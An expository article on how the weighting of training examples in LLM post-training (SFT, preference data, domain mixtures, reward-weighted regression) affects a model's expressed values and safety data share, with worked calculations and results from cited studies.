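# How the Weighting of Training Examples in Post-Training Shapes a Language Model's Values

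## What is an example weight, and where does it enter post-training?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained Llama model completes it with George W. Bush and continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, which has gone through post-training, generates Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

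Post-training also affects what an assistant refuses to do, and which considerations it favours when a question has no single correct answer. It uses examples, sometimes tens of millions, that do not all count equally. An example weight is the factor by which training multiplies the loss, or error, on one example. Developers set some weights on purpose. Others result from choices about sampling, file formats or averaging that developers may not think of as weighting.

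### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. The loss for each response token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Prompt tokens normally don't count toward the loss.

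Imitation requires someone to produce the right answer, but preference data only require an annotator, who may be a person or another model, to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can fit a reward model to these choices that gives any response a single score r. The loss on one pair, as Lambert writes it, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the difference between scores into a probability. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

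In mathematics or programming, software can check the answer in place of a reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for such tasks, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

Recipes differ in which of these stages they use and in what order. The six Arabic-centred models of *Jais 3* (2026) went through SFT, then a short preference round aimed only at stopping repetition loops, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics and Arabic grammar. Almost all of their explicit safety training is therefore in the SFT data, so the weight of those safety examples matters more than it would in a recipe with a general preference stage.

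### The weighted loss

The total that training tries to minimise is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, and wᵢ for that example's weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use this objective to strengthen or weaken chosen SFT examples: a weight of 2 doubles an example's contribution, and a weight of 0 deletes it. Ordinary training is the special case in which every weight equals 1.

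To see what the weights do, take one prompt with a few possible answers and a model free to give each answer any probability. Let W(a) be the summed weight of all examples that give answer a. The loss is then −Σ W(a) log p(a), and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, which means that W(a)/p(a) has the same value for every answer. Hence

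p(a) = W(a) / Σ_b W(b)

The best-fitting model reproduces the weighted frequencies of its data.

Suppose that 900 examples answer A and 100 answer B. With equal weights, the model learns to say B 10% of the time. If each B example has a weight of 9, the totals are 900 and 900, so the model learns to give each answer half the time. If each B example has a weight of 0, the probability of B falls to zero, just as if those examples had been removed. Only the ratios between the weights affect where the minimum is, so multiplying every weight by five moves the model faster but towards the same minimum.

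The same rule applies to reward models in another form. If annotators with total weight 900 prefer response A and annotators with total weight 100 prefer B, A's fitted score exceeds B's by log 9, or about 2.2. Multiplying the minority's weight by 9 makes the two scores equal.

The formula is a baseline for experiments on post-training, but it predicts any one model's behaviour poorly. Real models share parameters across prompts and stop training before the minimum. They also start from pretraining, so a deleted answer keeps whatever probability it had before. The way a model picks its output matters too. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will say A every time until B's weight passes 9, and B every time after that. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that post-trained models can lean further towards the majority opinion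 than their data did.

### Weights under other names

Most weighting happens through sampling, and few training recipes list a number wᵢ beside each example. A developer sets how often training draws from each source, and drawing from a source twice as often as its size warrants has, on average, the same effect as giving every example in it a weight of 2. A source's share of the training tokens also depends on the length of its examples. *TrajLong* (2026), a study of training on long and tool-using tasks, gives a domain's expected share of tokens as its sampling weight times its mean sequence length, divided by the sum of that product over all domains. Its general chat set has 207,865 records and its web-search set has 5,968, a ratio of about 35 to 1, but they make up 8.08% and 4.97% of the training tokens.

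The sampling weight a developer sets may differ from the weight applied in training. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a run in which instruction data had a configured weight of 10% but made up only about 0.1% of the tokens, because the small source ran out early and larger ones filled the space. That run mixed instruction data into pretraining instead of using a separate stage, but the same problem can occur with any sampler that does not refill an empty source.

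Repeating an example is the simplest way to give it more weight without setting an explicit one. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes doing this deliberately with pretraining data. Sources with an epoch count (the number of passes through the data) above one get extra weight, while sources with a count of zero are listed but not used in training. Sometimes the reason for repeating data has nothing to do with its content. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting SFT data into blocks of 64,000 tokens and discarding incomplete blocks. Two small sets of questions about system prompts would have lost text that way, so they were duplicated until they filled whole blocks, which meant that the packing rule determined their weight.

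Repeating the entire dataset does not change the ratios between weights, so by the formula above it should not move the minimum. It still changes the model, because training never quite reaches the minimum. With the number of updates held fixed, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better results from many passes over a small dataset than from fewer passes over a large one, even though using the small dataset gives every example outside it a weight of zero.

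Filtering also gives examples a weight of zero, sometimes with little change in the dataset's size. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares a raw SFT mix of 20,977 examples with a cleaned mix of 20,975. Although the mixes differ in size by only two examples, the cleaning removed 1,751 that contained stock refusals, which could affect how readily the resulting model refuses.

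The way training averages the loss also affects how much each example counts. Suppose a batch holds one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. If training averages over all tokens, the long response supplies ten elevenths of the total weight. If training averages within each response first, each response supplies half the total weight, so a token in the short response counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. A software default often determines which method is used. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that a default in a popular library made the weight of tokens depend on how the hardware split up a batch, and switched to a sum, which weights all tokens equally.

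Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that this fault had persisted in training frameworks that average within each small batch and then across batches. A token therefore counts for more when it lands in a batch with few response tokens. Because response lengths vary, this distorts almost every training step, and two frameworks still had the error when the paper appeared. The damage looks modest. Correcting this error alone raised an average score from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about the size of the spread between repeated runs. The tests covered mathematics and general knowledge but did not measure values.

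In preference data, the number of comparisons from a prompt or an annotator acts as a weight. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so a prompt with nine responses would have had six times the weight of a prompt with four. Lambert explains that OpenAI averaged the pairs from each prompt to prevent this. Similarly, an annotator who labels 2,000 pairs counts as much as twenty who label 100 each, unless the developer divides each pair's weight by the number of pairs its annotator labeled.

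Reinforcement learning adds a weight when it scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers are graded right or wrong and k of G are right, the prompt's weight in the update is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G. With 16 answers, this factor is 0.5 when half are right, about 0.24 when one is right, and zero when all or none are. A prompt that the model always gets right therefore has no effect on the update, however often it appears in the dataset. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already identified this dependence on difficulty. It also found that dividing by response length gives short correct answers larger updates than long ones.

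### Effective share

All these factors multiply, so it helps to have one number for the product. The effective share of a source, or of a person, is the fraction of the total training signal that it supplies. For SFT with averaging over tokens,

share(k) = Σ nᵢwᵢTᵢ over the examples in k, divided by Σ nᵢwᵢTᵢ over all examples

where nᵢ is how many times example i appears in the run (zero after filtering), wᵢ is any explicit weight, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens that enter the loss. If training averages within each response first, Tᵢ drops out. For preference data, comparisons take the place of tokens. Some developers already plan in roughly these units: the team behind *K2-V2* (2025) set the proportions of its SFT mix by loss tokens, about 10 billion in total, and not by documents.

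*Jais 3* shows how far apart the possible answers can be. Its developers assembled a pool of 174.4 billion tokens and drew a training mixture of 40.8 billion tokens from it, using 138 entries, each with a sampling weight. The figures for safety and identity data, about 259,000 examples, are as follows.

| Way of counting | Safety and identity data |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens in the pool | 0.06% |
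| Share of examples in the pool | 0.8% |
| Share of examples in the final run | 1.2% |
| Share of tokens in the final run | 0.22% |

The pool figures are low because most of the pool is general chat and replayed older data, and the run used only a small part of that data. The 0.22% figure is lower than the 1.2% figure because safety examples are short, averaging some 350 tokens against about 1,800 for the whole mixture. Since the loss averages over tokens, 0.22% is the best guide of the four, but it is not quite the effective share because it includes prompts, which the loss skips. The difference is large for the long-document questions, which take up 17% of the mixture. Most of that 17% is documents in the prompt, so the effective share of these questions must be far lower, and the shares of other data correspondingly higher.

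A published dataset, then, does not show how much each part counted in training. The weights may be in a sampling file, a line of averaging code or a footnote. In one SFT stage of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), an open model with unusually full documentation, developers tripled the tool-use data and reported this in a table caption. Tool use made up about 2.5% of the tokens in the original data and about 7% in the training run.

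A source's effective share does not determine how often the model gives that source's opinion, and response length can move the two in opposite directions. In the earlier example, suppose the 900 A answers have 20 tokens each and the 100 B answers have 180. Under token averaging, each side supplies 18,000 tokens, an effective share of one half. But the model chooses between A and B at the start of the response, where each example contributes only one token, so the ratio is still 900 to 100. The model learns B's wording thoroughly but says B only 10% of the time. Averaging within each response divides every token's weight by the length of its response, which lowers the chance of B to about 1.2%.

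### What counts as a value, and how to measure it

Whether any of this changes a model's values depends on how "values" is defined. A model's expressed values are the considerations its answers favour on questions without a single correct answer, as measured by a stated test. This definition leaves open whether the model holds values in any deeper sense. Every finding therefore depends on the test used, and the usual tests have different faults.

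Survey agreement compares a model's answers with those of groups of people. Liu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups' majorities disagree, which left 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. If the model matches the first group's majority n₁ times and the second's n₂ times, its agreement score is n₁/(n₁ + n₂), and 0.5 means equal alignment. The formula excludes answers that match neither majority. A model that matched the first group's majority on 30 of 200 questions, the second's on 10 and neither on 160 would therefore score 0.75 and appear partisan, even though it matched neither majority on most questions.

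Forced-choice tests give a model requests in which two values conflict, such as candour and tact, and a judge decides which value the answer favours. Many of these judgments together give a ranking of the values, calculated with the same statistics that underlie the reward model's loss. But one behaviour can serve more than one value. If a refusal is often the best answer for both privacy and intellectual property, a model that simply refuses more will score higher on both, and one habit will look like two values in the ranking.

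Refusal rates measure that habit directly, as the fraction of requests that a model declines. They are easy to collect and compare across training runs, but they are noisy because models usually sample their answers at random. In tests of *Jais 3*, a minority of safety prompts gave different results from one test run to the next. A small change in the refusal rate after reweighting may therefore be due only to random sampling.

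## How do developers choose the share of each data domain?

A domain mixture sets the weights of thousands of examples at once, so a developer who gives mathematics half of a training run and safety 5% has decided most of the weighting before looking at any examples. Some developers find these proportions by trial and error. Others train a small model that adjusts them automatically, or fit a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture. Every approach needs a measure for comparing mixtures, and a mixture's effect on expressed values depends heavily on what that measure leaves out.

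### Tuning by hand

The best-documented open recipes rely mostly on trial and error. For the supervised fine-tuning stage of Tulu 3, developers first built, for each skill, such as mathematics or coding, the mixture that scored best on that skill's tests, ignoring all other tests. They then merged these mixtures, added or removed datasets where a skill lagged, and cut down the largest sources.

*Tulu 3* tests what each kind of data contributes by removing one at a time from the final mix. Without the safety data, the safety score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely moved. For this reason, *Tulu 3* describes safety as "orthogonal" to the other skills. The average of the other eleven scores fell only from 57.1 to 56.5, so a developer without a safety test would have had little reason to keep the safety data.

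The developers of Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, trained one model on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then trained further models on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one category (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, they compared nine such mixes on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and instruction following, none of which tested safety. Adding safety data produced the lowest average of the nine, 27.0 compared with 29.0 for the base mix alone, with the largest drop in coding.

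Maximising this average would have meant removing the safety data, but the developers kept it, at about 5% of the SFT prompts. They said they included some of every dataset because each one generally helped on at least one test. Safety data did produce small gains on a general knowledge test and a chat test, but it seems unlikely that anyone included it to improve general knowledge.

The developers relied more openly on judgement for other choices in the recipe. For the preference stage, they measured the effect of removing or boosting each domain. Some results made little sense, such as lower coding scores after boosting coding prompts, so they used "expert intuition" to write nine candidate mixes and picked the one that performed best. They also capped prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of the mix, explaining, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month,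 you would too." In the SFT data, they effectively gave Chinese political values a weight of zero by filtering out reasoning that reflected them.

Reinforcement learning runs cost too much for the developers to choose the mix in the same way. They tried datasets one by one, then used roughly equal amounts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with slightly more from the domains that had seemed most effective. They reused the 7B model's mix for the 32B model. Safety had no domain of its own in this stage, yet the 32B reasoning model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the developers extended the run from 750 to 2,300 steps. Some of the general chat prompts, whose answers were scored by a judge model, may have touched on safety. Either way, a domain's nominal share did not reliably predict how much the matching score would change.

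### Small models that set the weights

The best-known automatic method, *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), comes from pretraining. It first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, and at each step compares the proxy's loss on every domain with the reference model's loss. The gap, called the excess loss, estimates how much more the proxy can learn from that domain, given its size.

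Domains with a high excess loss gain weight. If a domain has weight α and excess loss λ, its new weight is α·e^λ, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Two domains at 50% each, with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, would move to about 55% and 45% after one step. If the gap lasted for ten steps, the split would reach about 88% to 12%. A small correction keeps every weight above zero. The developers then average the weights over the whole run, discard the proxy and train the large model on the resulting mixture.

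On The Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text, this procedure raised the share of one source of web text from 11% to 61% and cut scientific preprints from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8B model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average than one trained on the default mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. But a larger proxy, with 1 billion parameters, increased a different source of web text the most, so the weights depend partly on which proxy the developers used.

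DoGE, a later method, replaces excess loss with an estimate of transfer, meaning how much learning from one domain helps with the others. It compares each domain's gradient, the direction in which that domain's data would change the model's parameters, with the combined gradient of all the domains. A domain gains weight when the two point the same way.

Both methods have practical problems. Pretraining usually passes over each text only once. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that the resulting noise can make the learned weights fluctuate widely, so finding a stable mixture may require a large part of the corpus. *DomainPilot* (2026) describes the cost of training a reference model from scratch as a drawback.

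Many developers now prefer to train a set of small models, each on a different fixed mixture, fit a formula that predicts scores from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted score. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this method for the pretraining of Olmo 3. They found that the number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of domains. They also found that very small models are less reliable. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as a 1-billion-parameter model did, with a rank correlation above 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters.

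### A fitted law for supervised fine-tuning

SFT starts from a model that has already been trained on another data mixture, so weights found on a small proxy may not suit the model a developer wants to train. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) describes a four-step algorithm that uses small experiments on the target model itself instead of a proxy.

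1. Take the same number of tokens from every domain, train the model on them, and record its validation loss, meaning its loss on held-out examples, for each domain.
2. Change the amount of data from one domain to a third, a half, double and triple the original, leave the other domains alone, and train again each time. Repeat for every domain. Three domains need 13 training runs in total, and six need 25.
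3. For each domain i, fit the formula Lᵢ ≈ Cᵢ·(Nᵢ + kᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ to the measured losses.
4. Use the fitted formulas to find the shares that give the lowest sum of losses at the full data budget.

In the formula, Nᵢ is the number of training tokens from domain i and N is the total. Data from one domain can also help with another, as when practice at following instructions helps with mathematics problems, so the term kᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ converts data from the other domains into an equivalent amount of data from domain i. Cᵢ and βᵢ control how quickly the loss falls as data grows, and Eᵢ is the loss that remains however much data is added.

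Because each extra token in a domain helps less than the one before, the optimizer tends to spread data across domains. At the best mixture, one more token would lower the total loss by the same amount whichever domain it was added to, among those that have a share. If it would help more in coding than in mathematics, moving a token from mathematics to coding would improve the mixture.

The fit uses five measurements per domain to set five constants, so a good fit is weak evidence that the formula is right. A better test is how well the resulting mixtures perform. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on four models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1-8B, with three domains: instruction following, mathematics and coding. At budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens, they trained each model on a grid of 21 mixtures and compared the best of these with the algorithm's mixture. They measured performance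 by perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss. On average, the algorithm's mixture had a perplexity 0.66% above that of the best grid mixture. It beat the best grid mixture in two of the twelve comparisons and did worst with the smallest model at the largest budget, where its perplexity was 2.1% higher. The best shares also changed with the budget, so proportions chosen in a small run may not suit a large one.

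### Reweighting the Tulu 3 data

Li and colleagues then applied the algorithm to the Tulu 3 SFT data, divided into six domains: general, knowledge recall, mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and safety. With Llama 3.1-70B, the optimization reduced mathematics from 57.77% of the tokens to 12.81% and raised safety from 4.65% to 25.25%, making safety the largest domain.

The results for the 70B model don't support the conclusion that the original developers undervalued safety by a factor of five. Li and colleagues also trained that model on two simple alternatives, one with equal numbers of examples from each domain and one with equal numbers of tokens.

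| Mixture | Mathematics share | Safety share | Perplexity on safety data (lower is better) | Safety score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.77% | 4.65% | 2.214 | 47.4 |
| Equal examples | 24.30% | 6.04% | 2.380 | 51.8 |
| Equal tokens | 16.67% | 16.67% | 2.312 | 49.0 |
| Optimized | 12.81% | 25.25% | 2.231 | 52.7 |

The optimized model was trained on more than five times the original share of safety data, but it predicted held-out safety examples slightly worse than the original model. Its safety score rose by 5.3 points, but the equal-examples mixture achieved most of that gain with a safety share of only 6%, and raising the share to 17% with equal tokens gave a lower score. The safety score therefore did not rise consistently with the amount of safety data. One possible explanation for the gains is that all three alternatives contain a much smaller share of mathematics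 than the original.

The other two models predicted safety examples better after reweighting, with perplexity falling from 2.355 to 2.235 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 2.433 to 2.239 for Qwen2.5-32B. So the 70B result may be partly due to something specific to that model, or to repetition. The Tulu 3 data has a limited number of safety examples, so giving them a share this large in a run of the same size means showing many of them several times. Li and colleagues suspect that repetition harmed precise instruction following. The optimized mixture raised that domain's share from 2.05% to 15.63%, and the 70B model's score on the corresponding test fell from 65.3 to 51.2.

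The safety score is the average of two tests. ToxiGen concerns toxic statements about groups of people, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. Neither test measures how often a model refuses requests, or which consideration it favours when privacy conflicts with helpfulness. Perplexity on safety data is an even less direct measure of values, because it depends on how well the model predicts the exact wording of held-out responses. GPT-4o wrote many of the Tulu 3 safety responses, so low perplexity mostly means that the model has learned to sound like GPT-4o when it handles a risky request.

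The experiment shows that the share of safety data judged best can rise from under 5% to over 25% when the criterion changes from the developers' own tests to an equal sum of six validation losses. The overall benefit of that change was modest. The optimized mixture gave the 70B model an average score of 63.8 across all six tests, compared with 61.1 for the original mixture and 63.6 for an equal-token mixture, which needs no algorithm.

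### The value judgement in the objective

The equal sum is a choice, and Li and colleagues say so: a developer who cares more about one domain can multiply its validation loss by a factor γᵢ. A short calculation shows how much depends on that factor. Ignore transfer between domains and suppose that they all share the same β. The sum Σ γᵢCᵢNᵢ^(−β) is then lowest when γᵢCᵢβNᵢ^(−β−1) has the same value for every domain, which gives

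Nᵢ ∝ (γᵢCᵢ)^(1/(1+β))

In the three-domain experiment, the fitted values of β lay between 0.043 and 0.051, so the exponent is about 0.96. The amount of data a domain receives relative to the others is therefore almost proportional to its γ. If the Tulu 3 domains behave similarly, halving γ for safety would cut its share from 25% to about 15%, and doubling it would raise the share to about 40%. The right choice depends on how much the developer cares about safety compared with the other five domains, which can't be determined by measuring the data.

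Setting every γ to 1 still involves the judgement, because a developer who split mathematics into algebra and geometry would count mathematics twice. DoReMi uses no downstream tests, but it also depends on how the data is divided. It tries to reduce the worst excess loss among the domains, so it gives no separate protection to a minority viewpoint scattered across a large web domain, whose loss is measured only as a whole.

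A domain with a γ of zero receives data only to the extent that it helps the domains with a positive γ, but its share can still be large. Li and colleagues tried to build a medical model from general instructions and medical questions. Their validation set contained only medical questions, yet the algorithm gave 67.7% of the mixture to general instructions. Accuracy was 76.8%, against 76.4% for purely medical data, so the general data was at least as useful as more medical data. Safety data helps other domains less reliably. In the Olmo 3 experiments, adding it lowered the average score on the tests that counted for the Instruct version, but raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9 for the Think version, which reasons at length before it answers.

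Many optimizers work with objectives that leave out safety and values. Chen and colleagues use 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering. *FastMix* (2026) describes an SFT mixture for a mathematics model, tuned to an equal blend of two mathematics benchmarks. The search took 2.2 GPU hours. That goal is reasonable for a mathematics model, but the search now takes so little compute that developers could easily apply it to a general assistant, and any effect on the assistant's expressed values would be unintended and unmeasured.

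Even a domain whose loss counts in the objective can lose nearly all its weight. *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) adapted DoGE to pretraining in six languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque). Each language had two sources, Wikipedia and web text, and the loss on all twelve counted equally. In the 500-million-parameter proxy, Basque web text fell to 0.28% of the mixture and Spanish web text to 0.39%, while Basque Wikipedia rose to 44%. Once a source's weight is close to zero, the proxy trains on too little of it for the weight to recover, so an early fluctuation can become permanent. The weights of whole languages fell less than those of single sources, but Catalan still dropped to 4.4% in one proxy.

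To counter this feedback loop, Lacunza and colleagues set a minimum weight of 2% for each source, enough to put a few documents from it in every batch. With that minimum, every source in the 500-million-parameter proxy ended between 6% and 10%. This suggests that the earlier near-zero weights came more from the feedback loop than from the text not being useful. The final models improved only slightly and unevenly, and different proxies still produced different mixtures. When that happens, they advise developers to choose the mixture that best fits their intended use, so a person still has to make the decision. The same loop could push a small safety domain, or one that represents a minority's opinions, to near-zero weight, and a minimum weight would be a simple safeguard.

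A low validation loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other tests. When Li and colleagues reweighted Orca, a second SFT collection, the optimized mixture gave Llama 3.1-70B the lowest average perplexity of the four mixtures compared, by a small margin. But the model scored 44.3 on safety, compared with 51.1 when trained on the original proportions. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch to validation data that differed from the tests, and to domains defined by the data's source rather than the task it taught.

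### Searching for safety and capability together

Some recent work does include safety in the search. *Thomson* (2026) describes an automated search for a DPO mixture that maximises the geometric mean of several task scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so this objective penalises a mixture that ruins one task to improve another. The search raised the objective from 0.20 for the hand-tuned mixture to 0.70. Training on the selected mixture improved a "Safety & Values" measure by 4.52% and reasoning by 5.09%, but lowered coding by 2.92% and writing by 3.29%. However, the best mixture for the small proxy models would have done worse than the hand-tuned one on the full-size model, so the developers had to continue the search at full scale to get their result.

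Other researchers vary the safety share directly to study the trade-off between safety and ability. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each training example comes from a safety set with probability ρ and from a medical set otherwise, and the number of training steps stays fixed. The researchers tried ρ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Moderate values made the model safer without reducing its medical ability, partly because the researchers had chosen safety examples with medical content. Higher values made the model safer still but weakened its medical answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for two general 7B models, but there the extra data did more to preserve refusals through later fine-tuning than to increase them straight after training.

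Adding safety data sometimes makes a model less safe. In *GR-SAP* (2026), a Llama 3 model's harmfulness score on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the safety share went from 10% to 30%, and *DataRx* (2026) found that models also became less safe when given more examples from a noisy safety dataset. The trade-off curves above cannot represent such a reversal, and neither can the formula of Li and colleagues, in which a domain's loss can only fall as its data grows. An optimizer that relies on either could therefore keep adding safety data after it has started to do harm.

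## How do reward-based methods turn scores into weights?

A domain mixture treats all the examples in a domain alike. Once a reward model or an automatic checker has scored individual responses, a formula can also convert each score into a training weight for that response. The formula affects how much a small difference in score changes the model, and whether training preserves an opinion that only a minority of the data supports. Most of these effects follow from algebra. The experiments on these methods mainly tested mathematics, medical knowledge, question answering and robot control, so they provide only indirect evidence about the values a model expresses.

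### Imitation weighted by reward

Write π(y) for the probability that a model gives response y to some prompt, and r(y) for that response's reward. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y). Developers usually have responses from an earlier version of the model, π_old, so it helps to rewrite the sum as

J = Σ π_old(y) · [π(y)/π_old(y)] · r(y)

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. If no reward is negative, setting u = π(y)/π_old(y) gives

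J ≥ Σ π_old(y) r(y) log π(y) + constant

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives this short proof. The sum on the right is ordinary imitation of the old model's responses, with each response weighted in proportion to its reward. The two sides are equal when the model is still π_old, so a change that raises the right side from there must also raise the expected reward. The bound becomes looser as the model moves further from π_old.

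The method is much older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) used it to train simulated robot arms. Peters and Schaal derived a similar bound from Jensen's inequality. Rewards can be negative but weights can't, so they first passed each reward through a function that is never negative and leaves the best solution unchanged. In a one-dimensional example, adjusting that function during learning made the method converge four times as fast.

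The usual weight today is exp(r/β), where β is a positive number called the temperature. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) write reward-weighted regression in this form in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. With this weight, the lower bound applies to the expected value of exp(r/β) instead of the expected reward.

The earlier formula for weighted frequencies shows where this training leads. Response y appears in the data with frequency π_old(y) and each copy has weight exp(r(y)/β), so a model free to fit the data exactly ends at

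π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1 their weights are 2.72 and 1, and the new model gives the first response 73% of the time. At β = 0.25 the weights are 54.6 and 1, and the figure is 98%.

Peng and colleagues reach the same expression without the lower bound. They look for the model with the greatest expected improvement whose KL divergence from the old model stays within a limit. In the solution, β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Many reinforcement learning recipes for language models subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward. They have the same optimum, so the formula also describes the model those runs would produce if they reached it.

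### What temperature and scale do to values

Suppose a model answers a request for feedback tactfully 90% of the time and candidly 10% of the time, and the reward model scores candour 0.2 higher. At a temperature of β = 1, training raises candour only to 12%. At β = 0.1 it reaches 45%, and at β = 0.05 it reaches 86%. A high temperature therefore keeps the model close to its earlier values, and lowering it lets even small differences in reward override them.

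Only the ratio r/β matters here, so multiplying every reward by 20 has the same effect as dividing β by 20. A published β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. If developers sample new responses from the updated model and apply the update again, the exponents add, so twenty rounds at β = 1 lead to the same 86% as one round at β = 0.05.

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect under the exponential formula, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, but it has a large effect when the raw reward is the weight. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of rewards that lie between 9 and 10. If two equally likely responses scored 9 and 10, the fitted model would choose the better one 53% of the time, but it would do so every time if 9 were subtracted from both rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues are concerned instead that large rewards make the training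 signal noisy. They also tested standardised rewards, which are calculated by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Some weights then become negative, and the method loses its strict lower bound.

The scale of the scores also affects how much weight each prompt gets. If one prompt's two responses score 3 and 2, and another's score 1 and 0, reward-weighted regression at β = 1 gives the first prompt 88% of the total weight, even though the better response leads by one point in both cases. If a reward model scores friendly conversation higher across the board than answers about self-harm, that difference alone will make friendly conversation dominate training.

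Advantage-weighted regression corrects this by using exp(advantage/β) as the weight, where the advantage is the reward minus the average reward expected in that situation. The two prompts then count equally. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the ideal distribution of answers to that prompt, so the correction matters only because prompts share the model's parameters. Peng and colleagues found that it greatly improved results on simulated control tasks, including teaching a humanoid figure to perform a spinning kick.

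They also capped the weights, because an exponential occasionally produces an enormous one. A good response and an excellent one count the same if both reach the cap. A cap might therefore protect a language model from a reward model that wildly overrates a few responses, but the weights would also no longer reflect real differences in quality among responses that reach it.

### Filtering as a weight of zero or one

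Filtered SFT keeps the responses that pass some test and trains on them with equal weight. In the lower bound above, this corresponds to a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses this to argue that developers who curate a dataset are already doing a loose form of reinforcement learning, with the filter as the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential formula gives the same result as β approaches zero, since the weight on failures goes to zero and the responses that pass keep their original proportions.

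A filter that checks only for factual errors preserves the old proportions. Candid and tactful answers both pass, so candour stays at 10% however strict the check is. If the filter uses a score instead, the result depends on the threshold. With candid answers at 0.9 and tactful ones at 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 leaves candour at 10% and a threshold of 0.8 raises it to 100%. No threshold gives a share between these two, whereas changing β moves the model gradually.

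One remedy is to use several thresholds. Qin and Springenberg describe adding a response to the dataset once for each threshold it passes, so the best responses appear several times. Another is to keep the actual rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues did this while training models to ask clarifying questions, and reported better results than with two variants of SFT and two of DPO. In their view, those methods discard information about how good each response was.

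Filtering also changes the balance between prompts. According to *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when rewards are pass or fail, an update from REINFORCE, the most basic reinforcement learning method, equals the filtered SFT update multiplied by the fraction of responses that passed. The two updates point in the same direction on any one prompt, but their sizes differ. If 2 of 16 responses pass, REINFORCE gives that prompt an eighth of the weight it would get from filtered SFT, which averages over only the successes.

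Giving failures a weight of −1 directly trains the model against them, which filtering does not do, but it is risky with stored data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can then keep improving the loss forever by pushing the probability of one bad response towards zero, which eventually damages the model. The paper's method gives successes full weight and reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Trained with this method on mathematics problems, 8-billion-parameter models matched the performance of a 70-billion-parameter one.

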